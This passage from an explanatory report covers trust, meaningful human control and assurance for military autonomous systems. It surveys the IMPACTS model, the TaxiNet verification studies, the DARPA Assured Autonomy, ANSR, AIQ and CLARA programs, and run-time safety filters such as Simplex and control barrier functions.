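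The advice about training is easy to accept. Fluid authority is riskier, because two team members can each assume the other is in charge. Pilots guard against this with a fixed spoken exchange whenever one hands the controls to another. A human-machine team would need an equally clear handover procedure that works even when the radio link is bad.

### The IMPACTS model

IMPACTS is an acronym for seven characteristics that Hou and colleagues say an autonomous system must have to gain and keep its human partner's trust. They developed it partly in response to six barriers to trust that the Defense Science Board listed in 2016, including machines' poor understanding of what people intend and inability to adapt to changing situations. The examples below are invented and concern an uncrewed aircraft helping a crew find a missile launcher.

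| Element | What the model asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The machine supports its partner's goal, and its behaviour makes that clear | The aircraft's display shows which area it is about to search and why that helps |
| Measurability | People can measure what the machine is doing | The crew can check how much of the area it has covered |
| Performance | The machine works predictably and reliably | It finds launchers about as often as tests predicted |
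| Adaptivity | The machine adjusts to the situation and to its partner's workload | It holds back minor reports while the crew is under attack |
| Communication | Information flows in both directions | The crew corrects a mistaken identification and the aircraft confirms the change |
| Transparency | The crew gets the right amount of information about the machine's reasoning | The aircraft shows the heat image that made it flag a truck |
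| Security | The machine resists interference | It detects false satellite-navigation signals |

To explain intention, Hou and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max accidents, in which the pilots wanted one action while the automation was attempting another. They also connect intention with ethics through the principle of double effect, which permits an action with a harmful side effect if there is no malicious intent and the expected good is at least as great as the harm. Machines have no malicious intent, so even one that kills people because of bad programming meets the first condition. As with Devitt's point about integrity, the useful questions are about the people responsible for the machine.

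The elements can also conflict. An aircraft that constantly adapts to its crew is harder to predict, and one that fully explains its actions over the radio may reveal to the enemy what it has found. A designer would need to know which element should take priority and when, which probably depends on the mission.

The Canadian team used the model to design a decision aid for attacking targets that appear during a mission. It guides the operators of an uncrewed aircraft through the checks and permissions they need before releasing a weapon. The main field trial took place in 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, a large exercise in Australia. The exercise was part of a research partnership between Australia, New Zealand and three NATO members (Britain, Canada and the United States), but it was not a NATO exercise.

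The experts who took part controlled several uncrewed vehicles at once and gave positive feedback. Hou and colleagues concluded that the aid was effective and the model useful for design. People with operational experience can quickly spot an impractical tool, so their feedback is worth having. But it has the same weakness as trust questionnaires, because experts can like an aid without using it well. It also can't show that all seven elements are necessary, because the aid's designers tried to include them all. A stronger trial would remove one element at a time, feed the aid some wrong information, and count how many bad engagements each crew stopped.

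*Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) makes the model part of a more ambitious plan for a system that continuously evaluates and recalibrates trust, because trust keeps changing. Hou calls this approach "homeostasis", the biological term for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. The system would need live estimates of the operator's trust and the machine's dependability, both of which are difficult to obtain. If the estimate of dependability were wrong, the system would adjust the operator's trust to the wrong level.

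### Trust in a joint headquarters

Most of this research concerns crews working directly with their machines. In a joint operation, which combines land, sea and air forces, an officer at headquarters may depend on another service's machines without ever having seen them.

In a 2023 analysis for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Michael Mayer divides the military uses of machine intelligence into three groups: software that combines and analyses data, autonomous vehicles and weapons, and tools that support decisions. His main point is that the difficulty of calibrating trust, the consequences of getting it wrong and the possible remedies all differ between these groups. The analysis draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

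Errors may be hardest to notice in software that analyses data or recommends actions. A soldier can see a driverless vehicle swerve, but an analyst whose software has merged radar tracks with satellite pictures sees only a symbol on a map. If the symbol is wrong, a planning tool may recommend a strike on it, and a third program may rank that strike highly. The officer using these programs then sees three outputs that agree. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If they all depend on the same radar track, and that track is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong together once in 10. Training the officer to trust each program correctly would not solve this, because the officer also needs to know where the programs get their data.

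People at headquarters also learn about machines from each other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that trust depends partly on reputation, which spreads through formal reports and gossip. One dramatic crash could therefore lower trust among units that have never used the system, while a less visible software repair might take months to restore it. The experiments on single operators cannot measure how reputation spreads.

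Research at this level is still early. In November 2025, NATO C2COE (2025) presented a joint study with the alliance-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre and Sweden's defence research agency on how people and machines could work together in operational command. The war in Ukraine may provide better evidence. IEEE's *International Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Symposium Agenda* (2025) lists a Ukrainian colonel's talk on the difficulties of working with uncrewed aircraft on the battlefield, alongside the results of a NATO survey on human-autonomy teaming.

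### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding and influence to answer for what a system does. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Dstl later gave a definition that engineers can use. They say people have this control when they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, whether to produce a desired effect or prevent an unwanted one.

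Control is different from trust, and an operator can have complete trust and no control. Suppose a ship's air-defence software proposes six engagements a minute, and each one needs an officer's approval. Checking a proposal properly takes 40 seconds, so the officer can check at most one or two of the six. After a year in which the software has hardly ever been wrong, the officer trusts it fully and approves every proposal immediately. That trust might be well calibrated, but the ship would fire at the same targets if no approval were needed. If one of them is an airliner, the officer has no real chance of noticing.

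A test engineer may be in the opposite position, distrusting a prototype but able to control it by keeping it inside a fenced range and switching it off if necessary. The ship's officer could not gain that kind of control by learning about trust. The navy would have to change the arrangement, perhaps by letting the software fire only in areas closed to civilian aircraft, or by adding people to share the checking.

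In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that do not require anyone to watch a screen. The system must respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. The ship fails the second condition if the officer does not understand how the software chooses targets and the admiral who approved the arrangement assumed the officer would check the targets.

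NATO's HFM-322 workshop examined how people can keep meaningful control of AI-based systems. Participants worked through scenarios and treated control as a responsibility of designers, trainers and commanders as well as operators. This is sensible, because an approval button alone is not enough to give people meaningful control. The evidence was expert judgement, which is useful for finding ways control might fail but can't establish how often it does.

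Measurement is still the weak point. After a 2024 symposium on meaningful human control in information warfare, NATO STO was still calling for "robust evaluation metrics" and warned that human factors might again be the first thing sacrificed for speed. Testers could plant wrong proposals in an exercise and count how many the crew stops before they take effect. They would also have to record why the others got through, to distinguish over-reliance, where the crew had time to check but didn't, from a lack of control, where nobody could have checked in time.

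### Whether one ally can accept another's evidence

Members of an alliance may have to rely on systems that only another member has tested, a problem that a country acting alone doesn't have. For example, a Norwegian officer may have to act on a warning from American software on a German ship, when only the United States has tested that software.

NATO's first step was to agree on principles. Its 2021 AI strategy lists six for responsible use:

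- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability, with clear human responsibility
- explainability and traceability
- reliability, which includes testing within well-defined uses
- governability, which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways
- bias mitigation

In 2022, allied defence ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put these principles into practice. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that would help companies and public bodies check whether their AI projects comply. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO also called for an alliance-wide testing, evaluation, verification and validation network.

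The principles give allies common criteria but no thresholds for meeting them. Two countries can endorse reliability and still disagree about whether one failure in 100 is acceptable. Each ally also keeps its own rules for approving weapons.

The European Defence Agency, which helps European Union governments cooperate on military research and purchasing, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. Written with governments, companies and researchers, it covers testing, human factors, ethics and existing standards. The European Union's AI Act had not settled these questions for defence because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The white paper is guidance, so it can help countries ask suppliers for the same kinds of evidence, but it cannot oblige one country to accept evidence that another has collected.

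Whether allies should accept each other's test results depends on how much detail they get. Suppose one ally tests a vehicle detector on 900 pictures taken in clear weather and 100 taken in snow. The detector is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% in snow, or about 95% overall. A northern ally expects snow on 60% of its missions, so the detector would be right only about 81% of the time there (0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70%). The northern ally would be wrong to accept the 95% figure, but it can calculate its own from the separate results. It might still want more tests, because with only 100 pictures, the snow result could easily be off by nine points.

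An ally may keep details of its tests secret so that they don't reach an enemy. Allies could send observers to each other's tests, or run their own test images on the other country's system without seeing how it works. The second method would also reveal less about the failures the owner already knows about.

Military aviation is an encouraging precedent. NATO has a common airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft, which makes it easier for one ally to let another's aircraft into its airspace, and the European Defence Agency supports a process through which national airworthiness authorities recognise each other's work. These arrangements took years to build and mostly cover designs that change slowly. An ally that accepts evidence about a learning-enabled component also needs to know when the owner retrains it, because retraining may invalidate the evidence.

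### Is the machine really a teammate?

Some researchers think calling a machine a "teammate" is a mistake. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that computers are not people, and that designers who try to imitate human partners neglect better designs in which people direct powerful tools. Unlike a human teammate, a machine doesn't share the danger, care about the outcome or face a court martial. Soldiers who hear it described as a teammate may expect loyalty and judgement that it doesn't have, much as some bomb-disposal soldiers did with their robots. Critics worry about language like that of Hou and colleagues, who write of giving autonomous systems "human-like integrity" so that they can "demonstrate their true leadership".

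The usual reply is that "team" describes how the work is organised and makes no claim about the machine's moral standing. People and software that depend on each other's actions do have to share information and avoid working at cross purposes, and the 737 Max accidents show what can happen when they fail to. The reply is fair as far as engineering is concerned, but it does not address how the word affects operators. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same system to some crews as a teammate and to others as a tool, then comparing how many of its wrong recommendations each group accepts.

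Responsibility has to stay with people under either description. Hou and colleagues cite a rule that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009 to replace Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people. Under the replacement, a person may not deploy a robot unless the combined human and robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics, so the duty falls on whoever deploys the robot.

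Devitt's proposal of "meaningful human command" develops this idea for operations that move too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise attentively. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients tell doctors what to do if they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" before a mission, with time to deliberate about what the system may do and in which circumstances. The commander would then be responsible for those actions, even if they happened in a fraction of a second.

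For the ship's officer, this would be more honest than an approval button that nobody has time to use. But a commander's directive needs stricter review than a patient's, because it puts other people at risk, whereas a patient's mainly puts the patient at risk. Like the Patriot's largely automatic procedure, a directive can suit one situation and be dangerous in another. It would therefore have to specify when it lapses, and a person or dependable mechanism would have to notice the lapse and stop the system in time.

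## Verifying learned components before deployment

A commander who decides before a mission what a system may do needs to know how often it will fail. Running the system many times and counting the failures works when it fails about once in a hundred runs, but aircraft must fail much less often than that, and measuring such a low rate by counting takes too long.

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p once this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/p hours. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 flight hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 300 days. A single failure during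 the test raises the total to about 474,000 hours.

The count applies to only one version of the system. If engineers retrain a network after 200,000 hours, they have to restart the count, because the new network may fail where the old one did not. Some of the old evidence is probably still relevant, but it is hard to work out how much. The X-62A's software changed so often during its test flights that no single version can have flown for long.

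Test hours also have to resemble the hours the system will face in use. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn that a model's accuracy on test data can make people overconfident, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will look like past data. They think this assumption is especially risky for government systems in contested environments.

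Formal verification can avoid some of these problems. It uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated set, including inputs no tester would think to try, and engineers can rerun the proof after each change without any test flights.

### A proof about two units

Many neural networks consist of simple units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Here is a network with one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two such units:

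y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose y is a steering command that must never exceed 1.3. A quick way to check is to bound each unit separately. Each unit outputs a value from 0 to 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because the calculation includes the case where both units reach their maximum together, which can't happen because one peaks at x = 1 and the other at x = 0.

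Splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on, gives the exact range. Below that point the first unit outputs 0, so y = 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Above it both units are on, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which rises from 0.5 to 1. The command therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 for every possible x, so the requirement holds.

Only one unit switched on or off in this example, so there were two cases. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty units can give about a billion, and 300 can give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

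Practical tools therefore often compromise by cutting the input range into pieces, applying the quick method to each, and cutting further only where the bound is still too loose. Cutting at 0.5 lowers the upper bound on y from 2 to 1.5, and cutting the upper half again at 0.75 lowers it to 1.25, which is enough to prove the requirement. But the computation required grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input into 100 pieces makes 100 million combinations for four inputs and 10²⁵⁶ for the 128 pixels of a tiny image.

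### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to develop what it called continual assurance. Under DARPA's definition, engineers provisionally assure a system's safety and correct functioning at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance during operation as the system and its surroundings change. The program funded tools for formal verification, test generation and detection of unfamiliar inputs, and released them through a public Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

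Teams tried these tools on air, land and undersea vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first phase, which included 18 months of research.

| Vehicle | Task | Methods | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's small test aircraft | Taxi along a centreline and avoid obstacles | Test generation in simulation, and monitoring of camera input | Steered around an obstacle, and stopped when the camera picture was noisy or obscured |
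| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | Follow a planned path around obstacles | Computer-checked proofs about software that separates ground from obstacles in laser scans | "Significant performance improvements" over a baseline |
| Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map | Vanderbilt University's tools for designing, training and checking learned components | Much less time and energy for the mission |

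These demonstrations are encouraging, but DARPA's account includes no failure rates, and the underwater result concerns efficiency more than safety. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

### Steering an aircraft by camera

The taxiing problem has the most detailed public record. Boeing built an experimental system around a neural network called TaxiNet, which takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it is off course. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

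*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers from the University of California and Boeing used a flight simulator to search for failures in such a system. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests, it started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The university researchers did not initially know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps.

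The VerifAI toolkit varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9%.

The results were useful because the researchers could trace the failures to causes. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light and veered off where an intersecting runway hid the painted markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moved across the picture after noon, and the erratic behaviour disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They then reran the failed tests with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network rather than the controller.

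The team then trained new networks on more varied images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

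Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype. The network with the best overall score also did worse than the other retrained ones on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the team further trained the network that had scored 82%, adding images of the intersection to fix a known fault, but its overall score fell to 73%.

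Searching for failures can't prove that none are left. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues at Stanford tried to prove that a smaller network on the same task would never let the aircraft leave the runway and would guide it towards the centre. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

The network took 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images and estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre, p, in metres and its heading error, θ, in degrees. The steering angle was −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the network estimated that the aircraft was 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, the aircraft would steer 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

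The difficulty was deciding which images the proof should cover. A proof about every possible pattern of 128 pixels would include random static, and nobody can write a formula that picks out the patterns that look like a runway, so the Stanford team trained a second neural network to generate runway images. This generator took the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of a dashed centreline was in view. Joining the generator to the steering network produced a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

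The proof then went as follows:

1. The team divided all positions up to 11 metres from the centre and all headings up to 30 degrees off course into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, a verification tool bounded the smallest and largest steering angles that any image from the generator could produce.
3. Equations for the aircraft's motion converted those angles into every cell the aircraft might occupy at the next step.
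4. Working backwards, the team marked each cell off the runway as a failure, then each cell that might lead to a failure, and so on. Every cell left unmarked was safe.

Under these assumptions, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. Most of the marked cells on the runway had the aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards. The method could not determine what happens from those cells, because it overestimates the range of places the aircraft might go. For heading errors below 10 degrees, the team also proved the second property, that the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

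This proof is much stronger than a good test score because it covers every starting point in the safe cells and every image the generator can produce for them. But the team trained the generator on simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore did not cover the low light or the runway intersection where Boeing's network had failed.

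### What limits these proofs

One limit on verification is the size of the network. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 inputs, compared with 128 in the Stanford proof. The Stanford team also trained a generator of a type that draws realistic images, but had to copy it into a simpler network of 1,024 units that the verification tools could handle.

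Progress on this problem has been slow since then. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still used the 8-by-16 images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analysed several time steps together, but each extra step added two inputs and made the combined network larger.

Choosing the images is a harder problem that faster computers won't solve. Nobody has a definition of "runway picture", so the generator is used in place of one, but it is itself a learned component that might be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested it by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw. This check revealed that an alternative generator had failed to learn parts of the centreline, but it can only test whether a generator covers images already collected. The team also had to exclude some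 of the generator's output because it contained visible flaws.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out what the network's estimates must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe, without defining the images. It starts by assuming that the estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. The analysis gives engineers a precise requirement for the network, such as never placing the aircraft left of centre when it is near the right edge, but they still have to find out whether the network meets it.

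A proof applies to a mathematical model, which may differ from the real world. The Stanford equations assume a constant speed of 5 metres per second and wheels that go exactly where the controller points them, so they leave out ice and crosswinds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists light, weather and camera imperfections as reasons why pictures in operation differ from the training set, and treats modelling the camera and the network as its main challenge.

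Even a small departure from the model can matter. *SAVER* (2024) used the same aircraft, runway and steering rule, but added random noise to every pixel. Starting 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course, the aircraft was supposed to have at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres, but it missed that target. The Stanford proof did not cover noisy images, so this result does not contradict it, but an official who had read only that the controller was "verified" might have expected it to cope with the noise.

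### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a proof or a set of tests covers only some images, it helps to know when the camera is producing others. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes software monitors that the university's researchers built for Assured Autonomy to detect such images. The monitors mostly use a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction.

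Engineers set aside some images from the same source as the training data and score each one for strangeness, for example by its distance from the nearest training images. Suppose they set aside 999, and a new image is stranger than all but four of them. They calculate (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.5%. If they have set the alarm to go off below 1%, this image triggers it. As long as new images come from the same source, no more than about 1% of them should cause a false alarm, whatever kind of network is involved.

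A camera that takes ten pictures a second would still produce about six false alarms a minute, so designers would probably have the system wait for several strange pictures in a row before raising an alarm. That would delay its response to a real problem.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed detections. Vanderbilt's researchers wanted these to be very rare, but testers can measure them only on the kinds of unusual input they think to include. The network can also be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. Boeing's retrained network still tended to drift several metres off the centreline near the intersection, even though its training set deliberately included many pictures of the intersection. A monitor trained on the same pictures might not have flagged anything unusual.

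### Combining learned and symbolic parts

Neema's next program, ANSR, started from the view that checking networks was not enough, because engineers had no reliable way to repair the faults they found. SRI explains that engineers usually retrain the network, which may not remove the fault. The fall from 82% to 73% in the taxiing study is an example. A safe fallback can prevent an accident, but a drone that keeps switching to its fallback will not complete its mission.

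ANSR's hypothesis is that many of these faults arise because networks cannot use background knowledge. Its teams therefore combine networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit facts and rules. DARPA (2022) argued that engineers can assure symbolic systems but that these systems handle real-world uncertainty poorly, while networks have the opposite strengths. If a drone's detector reports a truck in the middle of a lake, a rule that trucks do not drive on water could lower the drone's confidence. The rule would be wrong if the truck were on a ferry or a frozen lake, but an engineer could read and correct it.

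ANSR's three criteria for trustworthiness are robustness, supporting evidence and predictability. Explicit rules should help most with predictability, because they give an engineer something definite to check.

There is little public evidence that the approach works. DARPA named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator, but neither DARPA's announcement nor SRI's project page reports a score. The Pentagon budget figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* add up to about $47 million from 2023 to 2026. Funding drops sharply in the last year, which the article attributes partly to the program probably nearing its end. The hypothesis is plausible but remains unproven without a comparison between an ANSR system and an ordinary network on the same mission.

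### AI Quantified and CLARA

The networks in the taxiing studies are tiny compared with large language models, and nobody can check every on-off combination in a model with billions of parameters. DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program, announced in 2024, looks for mathematical theories that predict what such models can do. DARPA pointed out that slightly rewording a question can completely change a chatbot's answer, so a good score on a fixed list of questions guarantees little about how the chatbot will answer others.

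In AIQ, some teams develop theories that predict a model's behaviour with formal guarantees, and the software company Kitware separately tests the predictions on full-scale models under a $3.7 million contract, according to *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A theory that can be tested this way is more useful than another high score. Suppose a theory predicts that a model will correctly answer at least 90% of questions of a certain kind, regardless of wording. If the model gets only 850 of 1,000 reworded questions right, the theory is almost certainly wrong.

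By late 2026 the AIQ program had published methods but few numbers. Kitware had presented a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what developers claim about a system and under which conditions. AIQ's manager, Patrick Shafto, said in an abstract for a July 2026 talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that he would review the first year, but wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the talk included work using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such a proof can establish that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but tests are needed to check whether those assumptions are true of a real model.

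CLARA, the newest of these programs, is about systems made of many parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists the step from evidence about components to claims about a whole system as an unsolved problem. The taxiing aircraft shows why it is hard. Suppose its network sees ten pictures a second and gets 1% of them wrong, or about 60 in ten minutes. At that same accuracy, the aircraft will hardly move off line if the errors are scattered, but it will travel 30 metres on bad estimates if all 60 come in a row, perhaps at an intersection.

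DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) criticises the common practice of attaching reasoning software to a language model as an afterthought, and proposes building logic into the learned parts. Grosof, who manages the CLARA program, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. Tate's definition requires more, because an authority could fully understand a proof and still doubt the facts it starts from.

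Under CLARA's targets, systems must be fully verifiable, make no more errors than the best existing systems, and avoid computing time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Grosof shows how structure could help meet the last target. Describing how 600 yes-or-no statements vary together takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers in general. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it takes 60 × 2¹⁰, or about 61,000. This saving depends on the groups being independent, an assumption that would fail if, for example, fog blinded several sensors at once.

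It was too early for results in late 2026. DARPA (2026) moved the expected start to June 22, and the first phase lasts 15 months, so its final assessment should come around September 2027. One test will be how the idea handles the boundary between logic and perception. Grosof suggests a built-in rule against attacking targets too close to a school bus. A computer could prove that the system obeys this rule for every bus it recognises, but that proof would remain valid even if the system fired at a target beside a bus that its detector had mislabelled as a truck.

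## Run-time assurance: limiting a controller that cannot be verified

If engineers cannot prove that a neural network will always act safely, they can use run-time assurance, which puts a simpler mechanism between the network and the machine it controls. The mechanism checks each command before the machine carries it out, and changes or replaces commands that would lead to danger. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A did a similar job by hand.

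The mechanism works the same way whatever produces the commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial whose lead author works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes this as a major advantage because engineers can retrain the network without verifying the mechanism again. A record of failure-free flight hours, by contrast, applies to only one version of a network. According to the tutorial, engineers still need some confidence in the network itself. The tutorial also advises against using the mechanism where a simple controller would do the job, because the mechanism adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.

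### Checking a command

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks a rule will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rule.

Suppose a driverless vehicle is 10 metres from a boundary it must not cross and is approaching it at 4 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 8 metres to stop.

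1. The network proposes to accelerate by 1 metre per second every second for the next half-second.
2. The monitor predicts the result. The vehicle would be 7.9 metres from the boundary and moving at 4.5 metres per second.
3. The monitor calculates whether the brakes could still stop the vehicle in time. It would need 10.1 metres, so they could not.
4. The monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes. If the vehicle could still have stopped, the network's command would have passed unchanged.

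In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a trusted backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process-control software from about 20 years earlier. In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it as a safe way to upgrade control software while a system is running. New software could take control as long as an older, trusted controller was ready to take it back. The new software can be a neural network.

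The monitor in the example simulates the backup manoeuvre every time it checks a command. Engineers can instead compute the whole safe set in advance, which makes each check faster but is impractical for complicated machines. Simulation is easier to set up and adapts better to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

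Switching can restrict a vehicle more than necessary. The vehicle in the example could have held its speed for another half-second, which would have left it 8 metres from the boundary, exactly the distance it needed to stop. But the monitor could choose only between the network's command and full braking. Repeated switching between the two, which engineers call chatter, also makes the vehicle jerk and wears out its parts faster.

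The main alternative is a filter that finds the safe command closest to the one the network proposed. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to produce smoother control but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem for these filters too, and recommends Simplex for machines with limited computing power. It describes blending, which hands over control gradually, as hard to verify because the two controllers often share control. The paper proposes its own version of Simplex, so a reader might want a direct comparison on the same machine before accepting its ranking.

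### Control barrier functions

Many correcting filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose h so that it is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the designers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge, but more and more slowly as the machine gets closer. At the edge, where h is zero, the condition does not let h fall at all. A machine that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it.

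Suppose a small robot's controller sets its speed directly, and h is the robot's distance from a boundary. The robot is 10 metres away and α is 0.5 per second. If it approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 10, or v ≤ 5 metres per second. If the network outputs a speed of 8 metres per second towards the boundary, the filter reduces it to 5. The filter would leave a speed of 3 unchanged, as well as any command to move away from the boundary.

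If the network keeps commanding 8 metres per second, the filter keeps lowering the limit as the robot approaches the boundary, to 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. The robot's distance from the boundary after t seconds is 10e^(−0.5t) metres, which is about half a metre after six seconds and never reaches zero. With a larger α, the filter would intervene less, but also later. With α = 2, the command of 8 metres per second would pass unchanged until the robot was 4 metres from the boundary.

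The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition by minimising ‖u − u_network‖², the squared difference between the command it issues and the one it received. If the network outputs a command of 8 metres per second towards the boundary and 6 along it, the filter reduces the 8 to 5 and leaves the 6 unchanged, so the robot continues the part of its task that poses no danger.

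The guarantee in this example assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. If it did so only once every three seconds, a robot moving at the permitted 5 metres per second would travel 15 metres between adjustments and cross the boundary. For real machines, engineers can use a version of the condition designed for separate time steps, or run the filter often enough that the difference doesn't matter.

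Second, most vehicles cannot change speed instantly. If the command sets the vehicle's acceleration, it has no immediate effect on how fast the distance is falling, so the filter cannot enforce the condition unless the designers include speed in h. For a vehicle with the brakes described earlier, Hobbs and colleagues' formula gives h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to the boundary. At 10 metres, h is zero when v = √20, or about 4.5 metres per second. The 5 metres per second that was safe for the robot would be too fast for this vehicle, which would need 12.5 metres to stop.

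### STARS: a safety filter for learned satellite control

Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) was a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory program that combined these filters with neural networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. The networks learned to control the inspecting satellites by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. A point on the target satellite counted as inspected only if it was in view and in sunlight.

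During a mission, the network outputs a command to fire the thrusters or rotate the satellite, and a filter corrects the command if necessary. The filters covered 14 safety constraints, and Hobbs and colleagues list eleven kinds.

| Concern | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Keep a safe distance, slow down when approaching, and stay on a path that would avoid a collision even if the thrusters failed |
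| Movement | Stay within range of the other satellite, and do not move or rotate too fast |
| Direction | Keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, and maintain contact with a ground station |
| Resources | Keep parts at a suitable temperature, keep the battery charged, and stay within a fuel limit |

A correcting filter handled the constraints that engineers could express as barrier functions, and a switching filter handled the others, such as the fuel limit. Ordinary spacecraft have a crude backup called safe mode, which points the solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground. The STARS filters were meant to prevent constraint violations while the satellite continued its mission.

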